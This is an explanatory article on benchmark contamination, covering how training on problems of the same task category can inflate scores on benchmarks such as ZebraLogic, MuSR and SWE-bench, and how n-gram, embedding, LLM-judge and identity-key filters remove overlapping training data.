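# Benchmark contamination through shared task categories, and what filtering by task identity can remove

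## What counts as overlap between training data and a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each benchmark item consists of a question and the rule for scoring an answer. Developers try to keep these items out of the training data, because a system trained on the questions and answers may simply reproduce them. But a system can also train on thousands of problems of the same kind, some of them from the same puzzle-making program, without seeing any test item. This practice may raise its score, and a search for copied questions would not detect it.

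Benchmark contamination usually means harmful overlap between training data and a test, but researchers disagree about how similar the two must be to count. Three practical questions underlie this disagreement. How does practice on similar problems raise a score when none is identical to a test problem? How much of that practice is removed when developers delete training examples by label, such as every example from one kind of task or one software project? What do papers announcing new models disclose about such checks? These questions apply both to language models and to the much smaller networks that researchers train on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles.

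### The claim behind a test score

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) states the standard assumption that training and test sets share no members and are samples from the same distribution. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled X-rays, each from a different patient. Researchers set 2,000 aside at random, train a classifier on the rest, and use its accuracy on the 2,000 to estimate its accuracy on new X-rays. The training and test data resemble each other by design, which does no harm because the estimate applies only to X-rays of the same sort.

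Benchmark scores for language models are usually taken as evidence of a broader ability. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 logic puzzles to measure logical reasoning separately from subject knowledge. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, solved 81.0% of them. Few people need a model to solve logic puzzles, so the score matters mainly as evidence that o1 can make deductions elsewhere. If OpenAI had trained o1 on several hundred thousand such puzzles, the same score would still be good evidence of how it would do on the next puzzle, but much weaker evidence that it can make deductions in general.

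*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) offers the intuition that a model trained on three maths questions of one style may have to reason through the fourth, while a model trained on 10,000 may need only pattern completion for the next. The paper does not measure where reasoning gradually becomes pattern completion.

### Where test-like data enter training

Test-like data can enter at any stage of a language model's training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This text can accidentally include copies of a benchmark, along with puzzle books and forum threads. In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose the kinds of task and train the model on prompts paired with good answers. Many add a stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.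 Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often comes last. The model tries problems, and a program checks its answers and rewards those that pass. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual check for code, which is to run the model's program against a set of tests.

For Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists a main pre-training mix of 6 terabytes, about 2 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 reinforcement learning prompts. The sets used after pre-training are far smaller, but they consist almost entirely of tasks.

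Logic puzzles suit the last stage very well because a program can generate an unlimited number of them, each with a known solution. The same properties make them suitable for benchmarks, so developers who want training puzzles and researchers who want test puzzles are likely to write similar generators or share one.

### A ladder of overlap

In a zebra puzzle, the type of problem in ZebraLogic, the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues. One example from Lin and colleagues has three houses in a row. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in them, each with a different drink (milk, water, tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking, gardening). The solver gets six clues. Arnold is not in the first house, Eric drinks milk, and the photographer is not in the first house. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, Arnold drinks water, and the milk drinker is not in the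 second house.

The milk drinker can't be in the first house, because someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, and the last clue rules out the second. So Eric is in the third house and the cook is in the second. Arnold must be the cook, and Peter, in the first house, gets tea and gardening. The model returns the grid in JSON, a structured text format, and earns credit only if every cell is right.

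Training data can resemble this item more or less closely:

| Degree of overlap | A training example of this degree | Do researchers call it contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The same puzzle word for word, perhaps with other line breaks | Yes |
| Reworded copy | The same people and solution, with the clues in another order and in other words | Usually |
| Same template, new values | Three houses and the same clue sentences, with Maria for Eric and coffee for milk, or with a new solution | They disagree |
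| Same task category, new rules or sizes | Seven houses, or a type of clue that ZebraLogic lacks | They disagree |
| Same answer format | A sports timetable to fill in as a JSON table | Rarely |
| Same broad ability | A puzzle about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth | No |

An exact duplicate contains a benchmark item verbatim, apart from formatting. Spiesberger and colleagues found such copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that training stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. They infer this from the order of the stages and did not retrain a model for comparison. The score rose more during the previous stage, from 18% to 28.4%, although they found no copies in that stage's data.

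A semantic duplicate is worded differently from a benchmark item, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the item. Soft contamination is the presence of semantic duplicates in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues made semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles by paraphrasing the text, shuffling the clues and swapping whole categories, so that colours became shapes and "red" became "square". Only some of the overlap in the third row of the table meets this definition. If Maria replaces Eric and coffee replaces milk throughout a puzzle, the chain of deductions stays the same, so the result is a semantic duplicate. If the generator draws a new solution and new clues, the puzzle needs new deductions and is not a semantic duplicate, even though its sentences look just as familiar.

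*The Bicameral Model* (2026) shows how much a shared generator matters. Its system trained on 10,000 fresh zebra puzzles in each of 40 rounds. It then scored 93.2% on 1,000 further puzzles from the same generator, but 64.7% on ZebraLogic, which has different formatting and different categories of people and things. Other differences between the two sets, such as difficulty, may account for part of the gap. Only random generation separates the 1,000 puzzles from the training set, so a few small ones could also have appeared in both by chance.

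A task category is a kind of problem, such as zebra puzzles, that can produce many different items. A grid of N houses and M attributes has (N!)<sup>M</sup> possible arrangements before any clue applies, which is 216 for the example above and about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> for ZebraLogic's largest size, six by six. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) adds still larger puzzles, and *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) adds new clue types, eight more languages and red herrings, which are clues that carry no information. If a model were trained on either set and tested on ZebraLogic, there would be category overlap, meaning that the training and test data share a task category but not necessarily any items. A held-out category is one that researchers keep out of the training data under study and use only for testing.

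The similarities further down the table are less specific to zebra puzzles. Practice at filling in JSON tables can help a model lose fewer marks to malformed answers, regardless of how well it reasons. At the level of broad ability, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) groups ZebraLogic with the liar puzzles and law-school admission questions about ordering and grouping, as tests of logical reasoning.

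Tests at this distance can serve as control benchmarks, which test the same ability but do not resemble the suspect training data. If training raises scores on unseen items of one benchmark and leaves scores on related benchmarks unchanged, the result is shallow generalization. This diagnosis depends on how well the control matches the original benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues paired ZebraLogic with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and acknowledge that the match is poor.

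### Where usage divides

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak of information that signals the correct answer to at least one test example. This includes paraphrases but not skill that a model gained from other examples of the task, and they regard ordinary fine-tuning on a task's training set as clearly legitimate. Sources disagree about exact copies of test questions that appear without their answers. Palavalli and colleagues generally exempt them, while *DCR* (2025) gives them a separate contamination level.

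By contrast, Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, count training examples of the task as contamination when a developer advertises a result as "zero-shot" or "few-shot", meaning that the model has seen no examples of the task or only a handful. The two positions conflict less than their terms suggest. Palavalli and colleagues concede that earlier training on a task may invalidate a zero-shot claim, and Li and Flanigan object to such training because of that claim.

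Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count prior access as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the ability being tested. One of their five types, distributional contamination, covers new items built on an old template. To check for it, they propose that evaluators choose a set of harmless changes in advance, such as new names, altered numbers or regenerated puzzles, and report scores with and without them. This would expose a model that depends on particular names, but it would probably miss one trained on the whole output of a puzzle generator, because a regenerated puzzle would be as familiar to that model as the original.

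"Category overlap" is a useful term because it describes the data neutrally. "Training on the test task" means that a developer uses knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark when choosing training data, without using the benchmark's items. Whether this is cheating or sensible preparation is a separate dispute.

### Splitting by group

Medical researchers have had a version of this problem when they collected many recordings from each patient. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain it with four imaginary people and an algorithm that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2, and each contributes ten recordings. If the recordings are split at random, the algorithm is right every time. For example, when it is tested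 on a recording at 0.4 metres per second, its training data contains others at exactly that speed, all labelled "healthy", so it identifies the person and repeats the diagnosis. If all of a person's recordings are kept on one side of the split, accuracy falls to about 50%.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, express the same mechanism as an equation for synthetic data:

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

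Here $x$ is the list of measurements, $\beta^{\top}x$ is the part of the answer that a model can learn from them, and $b_e$ is an offset specific to the source $e$, such as one person or one device. The measurements carry no information about $b_e$, but a model with other examples from the same source can recover it by averaging the answers to those examples. A new source has no such examples, so the model loses the accuracy it gained from $b_e$.

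Overlap can raise test scores even when no example is repeated. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, checked 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients and found no two identical. Four image classifiers scored 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher when images from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. Li and Oluwadare could not tell how much of the increase came from recognising the patient and how much from similar anatomy or scanning conditions.

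Software data is grouped in the same way, by repository (one project's code and its history) instead of by patient. Functions from one project share conventions and often whole passages. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) trained models to spot security flaws in Java code. The F1 score of one model, UniXcoder, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.446 with a random split and 0.298 when no project appeared in both the training and test sets. The size of the drop varies a lot between datasets. *CommitBench* (2024), on writing descriptions of code changes, cites a 53% drop for an earlier dataset and finds a negligible one for its own, which it attributes to less overlap in the code. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) avoids this overlap by drawing its 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories that do not occur in SWE-bench, the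 benchmark it prepares models for.

A patient number and a repository name are both identity keys, labels for the unit an example came from. For a zebra puzzle, the key might be the template, the generator or the task category. An identity filter removes every training example whose key also occurs in the evaluation set. This is one form of decontamination, the removal of training data judged to overlap with a benchmark. The more common form looks for copied text by matching n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. N-gram matching can catch the exact duplicate in the table but will often miss the reworded copy. If the labels are correct, a filter keyed to the category "zebra puzzles" would remove everything in the first four rows and keep the JSON timetable.

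A filter's key determines which overlap it can remove. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared training sets for pathology models with four tests built from a shared cancer archive, and found more overlap by contributing hospital than by patient. Removing shared patients would therefore still leave overlap by hospital. But a coarser key is not always better. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), which predicts how long lines of code survive, got its lowest scores when it split the data by repository. It notes that such a split measures transfer to unfamiliar projects, which was not the question it set out to answer. To measure both, Ma and colleagues divided their largest repository between training and test and kept the others whole.

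The comparison with patients fails in one respect. A patient's walking speed is a nuisance in a test of diagnosis and can be excluded without loss. Zebra puzzles share the wording of their clues, which is a similar nuisance, but they also share the method of elimination, which is part of the reasoning ZebraLogic is meant to measure.

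## How are overlapping training examples found and removed?

A decontamination tool can compare a training example with a benchmark item by wording, by meaning, or by a label that records where each came from. Most developers compare wording. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says n-gram matching is the dominant method because it is simple and can handle huge datasets. It also notes that developers can delete either the matching training text or the affected benchmark items. Deleting benchmark items still works after training, but scores on the smaller benchmark can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

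### Matching copied text

An n-gram matcher first cuts each text into overlapping runs of n tokens. If the tokens are words and n is 3, the sentence "Peter lives in the first house" yields "Peter lives in", "lives in the", "in the first" and "the first house". The program then turns each run into a hash, a number calculated from the text, so that identical runs get the same number. A hash that occurs in both the training data and the benchmark indicates a possible copy. Looking up a hash is fast, and the program doesn't have to compare every training document with every benchmark item.

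Real tools use longer runs, and *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes matching with runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. Longer runs match fewer stock phrases but miss more lightly edited copies. If someone changes every tenth word of a puzzle, the copy still shares runs of eight words with the original, but no run of 13. The program must then turn the matches into a score, such as the number of matching n-grams, the total number of matching tokens, or the length of the longest match in tokens. For two separate matching runs of eight tokens, these scores would be 2, 16 and 8.

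A single match is enough in the procedure that Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, used to build a public training set for reasoning models. They discard a training example if it shares any 13-gram with a test question. They also discard it if its Indel similarity to a test question reaches 75%. This measure depends on how many characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other:

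$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Eric drinks milk." and "Eric drinks water." share 13 characters in order, counting spaces and the full stop. Dividing by the longer sentence's 18 characters gives a similarity of 72%, just below the 75% threshold. In a whole puzzle, swapping one drink would change only a few characters, so the similarity would stay far above the threshold.

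Each rule catches some examples that the other misses. The shared sequence can't be longer than the shorter text, so Indel similarity reaches 75% only if the shorter text is at least three quarters as long as the other. It therefore misses a test question inside a long forum post, which the 13-gram rule catches. The 13-gram rule misses a question if a word in every line has been replaced by a synonym, and it can't apply to a question of fewer than 13 tokens, but Indel similarity can catch both.

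Guha and colleagues chose these thresholds by experiment. They assembled 3,092 contaminated examples from three benchmarks and wrote 3,000 clean questions. Some contaminated examples were exact copies, and others had extra text around the question, synonyms and renamed variables, or changes to formatting and sentence order. The final settings missed 12 of the contaminated examples and discarded 1.4% of the clean ones. A lower similarity threshold or a shorter n-gram would have discarded many more clean examples. The contaminated examples did not include new problems built on a benchmark's template, so the experiment gives no evidence about category overlap.

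A rule that needs only one match can nevertheless remove a whole category by accident. Suppose a generator opens every puzzle with the same 20-word instruction, and the benchmark uses the same generator. Every training puzzle from that generator shares a 13-gram with the test, so the filter discards them all. If the developers change the tenth word of the instruction in their own copy, the longest matching run in the instruction is only ten words, so puzzles with new clues pass the filter even though they give the model the same practice.

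### Searching for edited copies

The tool for Olmo 3, called decon, uses a more forgiving search. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, treat contamination as approximate substring search, which means finding a benchmark item somewhere inside a longer document even if some of the words differ. They applied decon to midtraining, a late stage of pre-training on selected high-quality data, and to the stage after it, which extends the length of text the model can handle. They concentrated on these stages because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The search runs as follows:

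1. Decon divides each benchmark item into a question, an answer and a passage, if the item has all three. It builds an index that lists, for every n-gram in the benchmarks, the items that contain it.
2. It samples n-grams from a training document at regular intervals and looks them up. Most match nothing.
3. When one matches, decon works outwards from it in both directions and records which further n-grams of each candidate item it finds. It drops a candidate after 11 misses, and stops when no candidates remain or the document ends.
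4. It scores the overlap with each item, and the developers remove the document if the score passes a threshold.

Allowing some misses means that edited copies can still be found. Changing one word changes every n-gram that includes it, so with five-word n-grams a single edit causes five misses. Allowing 11 misses is enough to match a copy with a few edits, but not one that has been completely reworded.

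The overlap score gives more weight to rare n-grams:

$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \mathrm{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \mathrm{idf}(y)}$$

Here $U_t$ is the set of distinct n-grams in the training segment and $U_e$ the set in the benchmark item. The weight $\mathrm{idf}$, short for inverse document frequency, is high for n-grams that occur in few documents. Suppose a zebra puzzle has ten n-grams. Six come from standard clue wording and weigh 1 each, and four are specific to this puzzle and weigh 5 each, for a total of 26. A training puzzle that shares only the standard wording scores 6/26, or 0.23. One that shares only the four specific n-grams scores 20/26, or 0.77. A plain count would reverse the ranking, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The weighting makes decon better at finding copies of an item but less likely to flag a new puzzle from a familiar template.

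Decon then combines the scores for the parts of the item. If an item has a question and an answer, the question counts for 0.75 and the answer for 0.25. If it also has a passage, the question, answer and passage count for 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A short question is weaker evidence, so decon moves some of its weight to the other parts. In an item without a passage, a question with ten distinct n-grams keeps three quarters of its usual weight, so it falls from 0.75 to about 0.56 and the answer gains the difference. Ettinger and colleagues began scoring the parts separately after an early version mishandled DROP, a reading test with short questions about a passage. They also made decon compare the full text of multiple-choice answers, because a match on the letter "B" isn't evidence of overlap.

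Ettinger and colleagues say that short texts need a stronger match, but their formula as printed would make long texts harder to flag. It multiplies the overlap by 1 for lengths up to 20 and by a factor that falls to 0.8 at a length of 50. The formula has the intended effect if the factor multiplies the threshold instead.

What a text search removes depends on which parts of a benchmark it looks for. Some of the Olmo evaluations use a benchmark's own training questions to get a larger sample, so the developers removed training examples that matched any part of each benchmark. For DROP, they deleted more than 60,000 examples from sources such as Flan, a dataset made by inserting benchmark questions into templates. Because the search included the benchmark's training questions, it removed some of the examples that a filter by task category would have removed. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge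 that a lower score after such a deletion could reflect either less memorisation or less practice on that kind of question.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a similar index that weights rare n-grams more heavily. Its developers raised the run length needed to match a question from five tokens to eight. The tool records the file and line of each match and logs every line it removes, so others can check the deletions. *K2-Horizon* states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

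### Asking a model whether two problems match

To find paraphrases, developers compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists $a$ and $b$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

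Comparing embeddings catches "the person who drinks milk is Eric" as a paraphrase of "Eric drinks milk". But two zebra puzzles that need entirely different deductions may also have very similar embeddings, because both are about houses, drinks and hobbies. A cut-off based on similarity alone therefore either misses some paraphrases or deletes many unrelated puzzles.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) follows the embedding search with a check by a language model. The search retrieves the k training examples most similar to each test item, and the model checks whether each one is a rewording of that item. With 500 test items and k set to 5, the model checks 2,500 pairs. Without the search, it would have to check 500 million pairs for a training set of a million examples.

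The shortlist can miss overlapping examples when the training data contain many similar puzzles. If a generator produced 1,000 rewordings of one test item and k is 5, the model checks only five of them. The other 995 stay in the training data unless the developers repeat the search after each round of deletions.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two language models, starts from the training examples instead. Its pipeline first reduces each example to the problem statement and removes text that recurs across the dataset, such as a standard instruction. This prevents the accidental matches on boilerplate described above. The pipeline then compares the remaining text with every benchmark question, using both n-grams and embeddings, and sends the most likely matches to a language model judge. The judge gives each pair one of six labels, of which four count as contamination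 (direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage and method leakage) and two count as harmless (style overlap and no contamination). The judge also rates severity, and the developers delete only the severe cases, which made up about 0.09% of the data used after pre-training.

The amount of category overlap that remains depends on the labels. A training puzzle with ZebraLogic's format but a new solution could be labeled style overlap, which is kept, or method leakage, which may be removed. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) describes a pipeline for reinforcement learning data with similar labels. The pipeline looks for exact matches, then for shared runs of 8 and 13 tokens, then for similar embeddings. A judge sorts some of the resulting pairs into "same", "subsumes", "variant" and "different", and fixed similarity rules determine the rest. The pipeline flags pairs that the judge calls "same" or "subsumes",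 but not those it calls "variant".

This makes semantic duplicates hard to classify, because a judge could reasonably classify the earlier puzzle as a variant if Maria replaced Eric and coffee replaced milk. Two developers could run the same search and delete different amounts of data because they worded the judge's instructions differently.

### Filtering by identity

An identity filter ignores wording and meaning and relies on labels. Let $D$ be the training set, $T$ the evaluation set, and $g$ a key function that assigns an identity key to every example. Then $K$ is the set of keys in the evaluation set, and $D'$ is the training data that remain:

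$$K = \{\, g(t) : t \in T \,\}, \qquad D' = \{\, x \in D : g(x) \notin K \,\}$$

With the task category as the key, even an exact copy of a test puzzle stays if somebody has labelled it "reading comprehension".

The table compares five choices of $g$:

| Key | What the filter removes | Closest material that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Every record of that puzzle, such as several worked solutions to it | A new puzzle from the same template |
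| Template | All puzzles with that set of sentence patterns | Puzzles from the same program's other templates |
| Generator | Everything that program produced | Zebra puzzles from another program |
| Task category | All zebra puzzles, whoever wrote them | Liar puzzles and seating puzzles |
| Code repository | All tasks from that software project | The same kind of bug in another project |

Some of these keys nest. If each puzzle comes from one template and each template belongs to one generator, examples that share a puzzle also share a template and a generator. Filtering by generator then removes everything that filtering by template would remove, and usually more. Generators and categories don't necessarily nest, because one program may produce both zebra puzzles and ciphers, and several programs may produce zebra puzzles. Filtering by generator could then delete ciphers that the benchmark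 doesn't test while keeping zebra puzzles from another program.

An invented example shows how the filters differ. A developer has 1,000 training puzzles, 100 from each of ten generators, and each generator covers one category. The benchmark covers four of those categories: zebra puzzles, ciphers, sudoku and number sequences. The training data use the same names for three of them but call the zebra puzzles "Einstein riddles". Four training puzzles are copies of test items. Three are in the categories with matching names, and one is an Einstein riddle.

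Text matching removes the four copies and leaves 996 puzzles, 396 of which belong to categories in the benchmark. An identity filter on category names removes 300 puzzles, including three of the copies. The 700 it leaves include all 100 Einstein riddles, one of which is the fourth copy. Running both filters removes that copy too and leaves 699 puzzles. The other 99 Einstein riddles stay until someone notices that the benchmark has the same category under another name and maps one name to the other. With the names mapped, the identity filter removes 400 puzzles and leaves 600, none of which belong to a category in the benchmark.

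Mapping task names to shared categories requires judgement, because a category can be too broad. If the developer maps both "zebra puzzles" and "liar puzzles" to "logic puzzles", the filter deletes liar puzzles even when the benchmark contains only zebra puzzles. This may be right if the benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning in general, but it removes much more than familiarity with one format.

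Software projects have more standard names, so code examples are commonly filtered by repository. In SWE-bench, an AI agent receives a codebase and a problem description from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and must write a change that passes the project's tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* applied the repository filter in advance by collecting tasks only from projects that are not in SWE-bench. Those tasks otherwise follow SWE-bench closely, with the same required output and scoring method and the same kind of problem description. Filtering by repository therefore removes familiarity with particular projects but leaves the task category fully shared.

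*daVinci-Env* (2026), which has 45,300 training tasks from 12,800 repositories, used a narrower filter. It excluded individual tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, or in another collection, SWE-rebench. Other tasks from the same projects can stay, so a model may still learn how a test project's code is organised.

Matching individual tasks by identifier also fails when collections name them differently. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) drew on three collections whose naming schemes could not produce a SWE-bench-style name. It found no shared task names, but treated this as weak evidence that no tasks overlapped and relied on a check by repository. That check found one of the 12 SWE-bench Verified projects, the web framework Flask, in the training data. Two sets of 7,500 tasks each contained one Flask task, and neither was the Flask task in the benchmark. A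 strict repository filter would remove both, although one task in 7,500 is unlikely to affect a score much.

Training tasks may not be independent of a benchmark even when the two share no repositories. *ThunderSync* (2026) points out that the makers of SWE-smith, a set of synthetic coding tasks, showed a model a problem description from SWE-bench Verified as an example of style. The model then wrote descriptions for other projects, so the benchmark's text influenced training tasks that a repository filter would pass. The *ThunderSync* protocol therefore combines the methods. Researchers first compare task names, repositories and hashes of the instructions, solutions and tests. They then trace the origin of any suspected paraphrase, and if they confirm that it derives from the benchmark, they exclude the whole family of tasks from that source. They record doubtful cases as doubtful rather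 than certifying them as clean.

### Making keys from judged similarity

Some collections have no labels that group similar tasks. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes one such collection, with more than 10,000 tasks for computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Language models had written the tasks for 200 programs, and the researchers needed to divide the tasks into training and test sets.

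The researchers asked a language model to rate each pair of tasks for the same program on an eight-point scale. A score of 1 means the tasks are unrelated, 2 means they are somewhat similar, and 3 means they share some similar steps but have different goals. At 4 the tasks are nearly interchangeable, at 5 one rephrases the other, and at 6 they are duplicates. Scores of 7 and 8 mean that one task contains the other. The researchers then built a graph of the tasks, linking every pair that scored 4 or more. They put each connected component, a group of tasks linked directly or through other tasks, entirely in either the training set or the test set.

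Components must stay whole because two tasks with no link to each other can both overlap with a third. Suppose task A is to make a sales chart, task C is to export the sales report, and task B is to do both. B is linked to A and C because it contains them, but A and C are not linked to each other. If A went into the training set and C into the test set, B would overlap with a task in the other set wherever it was placed. Keeping all three in the same set avoids this. In the notation above, $g(x)$ is the component that contains $x$, and no key occurs in both sets.

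Chains of linked tasks did not join most of the collection into one component, which would have made a split impossible. Of 434,699 pairs, 2,847 scored 4 or more, and 94.3% of the 10,618 components contained a single task. The rest averaged between three and four tasks. The main text of *Gym-Anything* describes assigning components at random, while its appendix describes assigning the largest first, each to whichever side is further from its target size. Either method keeps linked tasks together. The split produced 9,720 training tasks and 2,500 test tasks.

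The threshold permits a good deal of overlap by design. The scale describes a score of 3 as "common and acceptable", and 98.2% of all pairs received it. The judge's instructions reserved scores of 4 and above for tasks that are interchangeable or contain one another. Training on this split therefore covers many of the steps that test tasks in the same program require, such as finding a menu or saving a file. The model's test score measures how well it handles new tasks in software it was trained on.

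The judge also never compared tasks across programs. The collection includes both LibreOffice Calc and Microsoft Excel, so a spreadsheet task in one program could be in the training set while its equivalent in the other was in the test set. Splitting by program would keep all Excel tasks in the same set, but Calc tasks could still end up in the other. Keeping all spreadsheet tasks in the same set would require splitting by type of program.

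## Can training raise scores on test items it never contained?

Most decontamination removes copies of test items but keeps other problems of the same kind. This matters only if training on those problems raises scores on test items that the model has not seen in any wording. Researchers can measure the effect by training a model on some problems from a source and testing it on held-out problems from the same source.

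### An early comparison with GPT-2

Palavalli and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They divided each of five datasets into three equal parts: a training set, a test set and further examples that they called in-domain data. They gave some models extra pre-training on the test set and others on the in-domain data, then fine-tuned every model on the training set.

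On three datasets for summarising articles and conversations, models given extra training on the test set scored about the same as those given extra training on in-domain data, and most models in both groups beat those that were only fine-tuned. GPT-2 seems to have gained mainly from more training on summarisation, whether or not that training used the test set. On two question-answering datasets, training on the test set tended to help more than training on in-domain data, as long as the questions and answers roughly kept the test's format.

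Format mattered in other ways too. The model gained less when the researchers turned the open questions of SQuAD, a reading test, into multiple-choice questions for the extra pre-training. Summaries without their documents generally did not help. But on a multiple-choice test about children's books, deleting the wrong options from the extra data worked better than most of the alternatives, even though it made the format less like the test's. These results come from one small model, and the researchers added the extra data at the end of its pre-training, when it may have had an unusually large effect.

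### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a related experiment on Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025. They split a benchmark in half and fine-tuned the model on exact or semantic duplicates of one half. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, wrote a worked solution for each training problem. The researchers then tested Olmo 3 on both halves, with eight attempts at each question, and on a control benchmark.

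If a model trains on half of the test items and improves only on that half, it has probably memorised particular items. If it improves on both halves but not on the control, the gain is shallow generalization.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Seen" is the half of the benchmark whose duplicates were in the training data. Where one figure spans both halves, it is the score on the whole benchmark.

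| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, with TrueDetective | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Merely similar text | 65.3–68.6 | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic, with ARC-Challenge | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
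| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates, one or two changes | 36.0–39.2 | 36.0–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Merely similar text | 22.9 | 22.9 | not given |
| MBPP, with HumanEval | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Merely similar text | 48.8 | 48.8 | 53.1 |

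The clearest result comes from the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR. For each mystery, a program builds a logic tree of facts, and a language model writes a long story around it. The solver chooses between two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. The researchers made three kinds of semantic duplicate. The closest is a new story written from the same tree, the next changes one suspicious fact, and the most distant changes everything about the innocent suspect.

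Training on exact duplicates raised scores by 21.9 points on the seen half of the mysteries and 21.3 points on the unseen half, so training on a particular mystery gave almost no extra gain on that mystery. All three kinds of semantic duplicate raised scores by about as much. The researchers had searched Olmo 3's training data for MuSR-like problems and found none, so the unseen half was probably new to the model.

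The control score hardly moved, but this is weak evidence that Olmo 3 learned nothing more general. TrueDetective's detective puzzles are so hard that 28% is close to what guessing would give. A model could become noticeably better at weighing evidence and still fail nearly all of them. Scores on six other benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points, but those cover science, common sense and reading, which are even less like murder mysteries.

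The training method may also have kept the gains narrow. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ limits the size of $B$ and $A$. The researchers used a rank of 16, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns gets a correction with 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Such a correction might be enough to teach the model a template but not to improve its reasoning.

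Spiesberger and colleagues answer that LoRA can come close to full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and that any limit from using LoRA applied equally to every kind of training data. The second point supports the comparison between exact and semantic duplicates. It gives less support to the claim that the gains are shallow, because LoRA could have kept the control score low in every run.

### Logic puzzles and programming problems

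On ZebraLogic, training on exact duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 6.5 points, but training on semantic duplicates did not raise it. Paraphrased puzzles left it at 36.2%. When the duplicates combined shuffled clues, swapped categories and paraphrased text, scores on both halves fell to about 28%.

An intermediate version of *soft contamination* (2026) tentatively explains the fall to 28% by accumulated differences from the test. Swapping the categories also changes Opus 4.5's worked solutions, and three changes together may make the training text too different from the original puzzles. This could explain the fall, but not why plain paraphrases failed, since they kept every name and value.

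It is also uncertain whether the gain from exact duplicates was generalisation, because Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of many ZebraLogic puzzles. Fine-tuning on one half of the benchmark may have helped the model recall puzzles from the other half, which would raise scores just as generalisation would. ARC-Challenge is too poorly matched a control to distinguish the two explanations.

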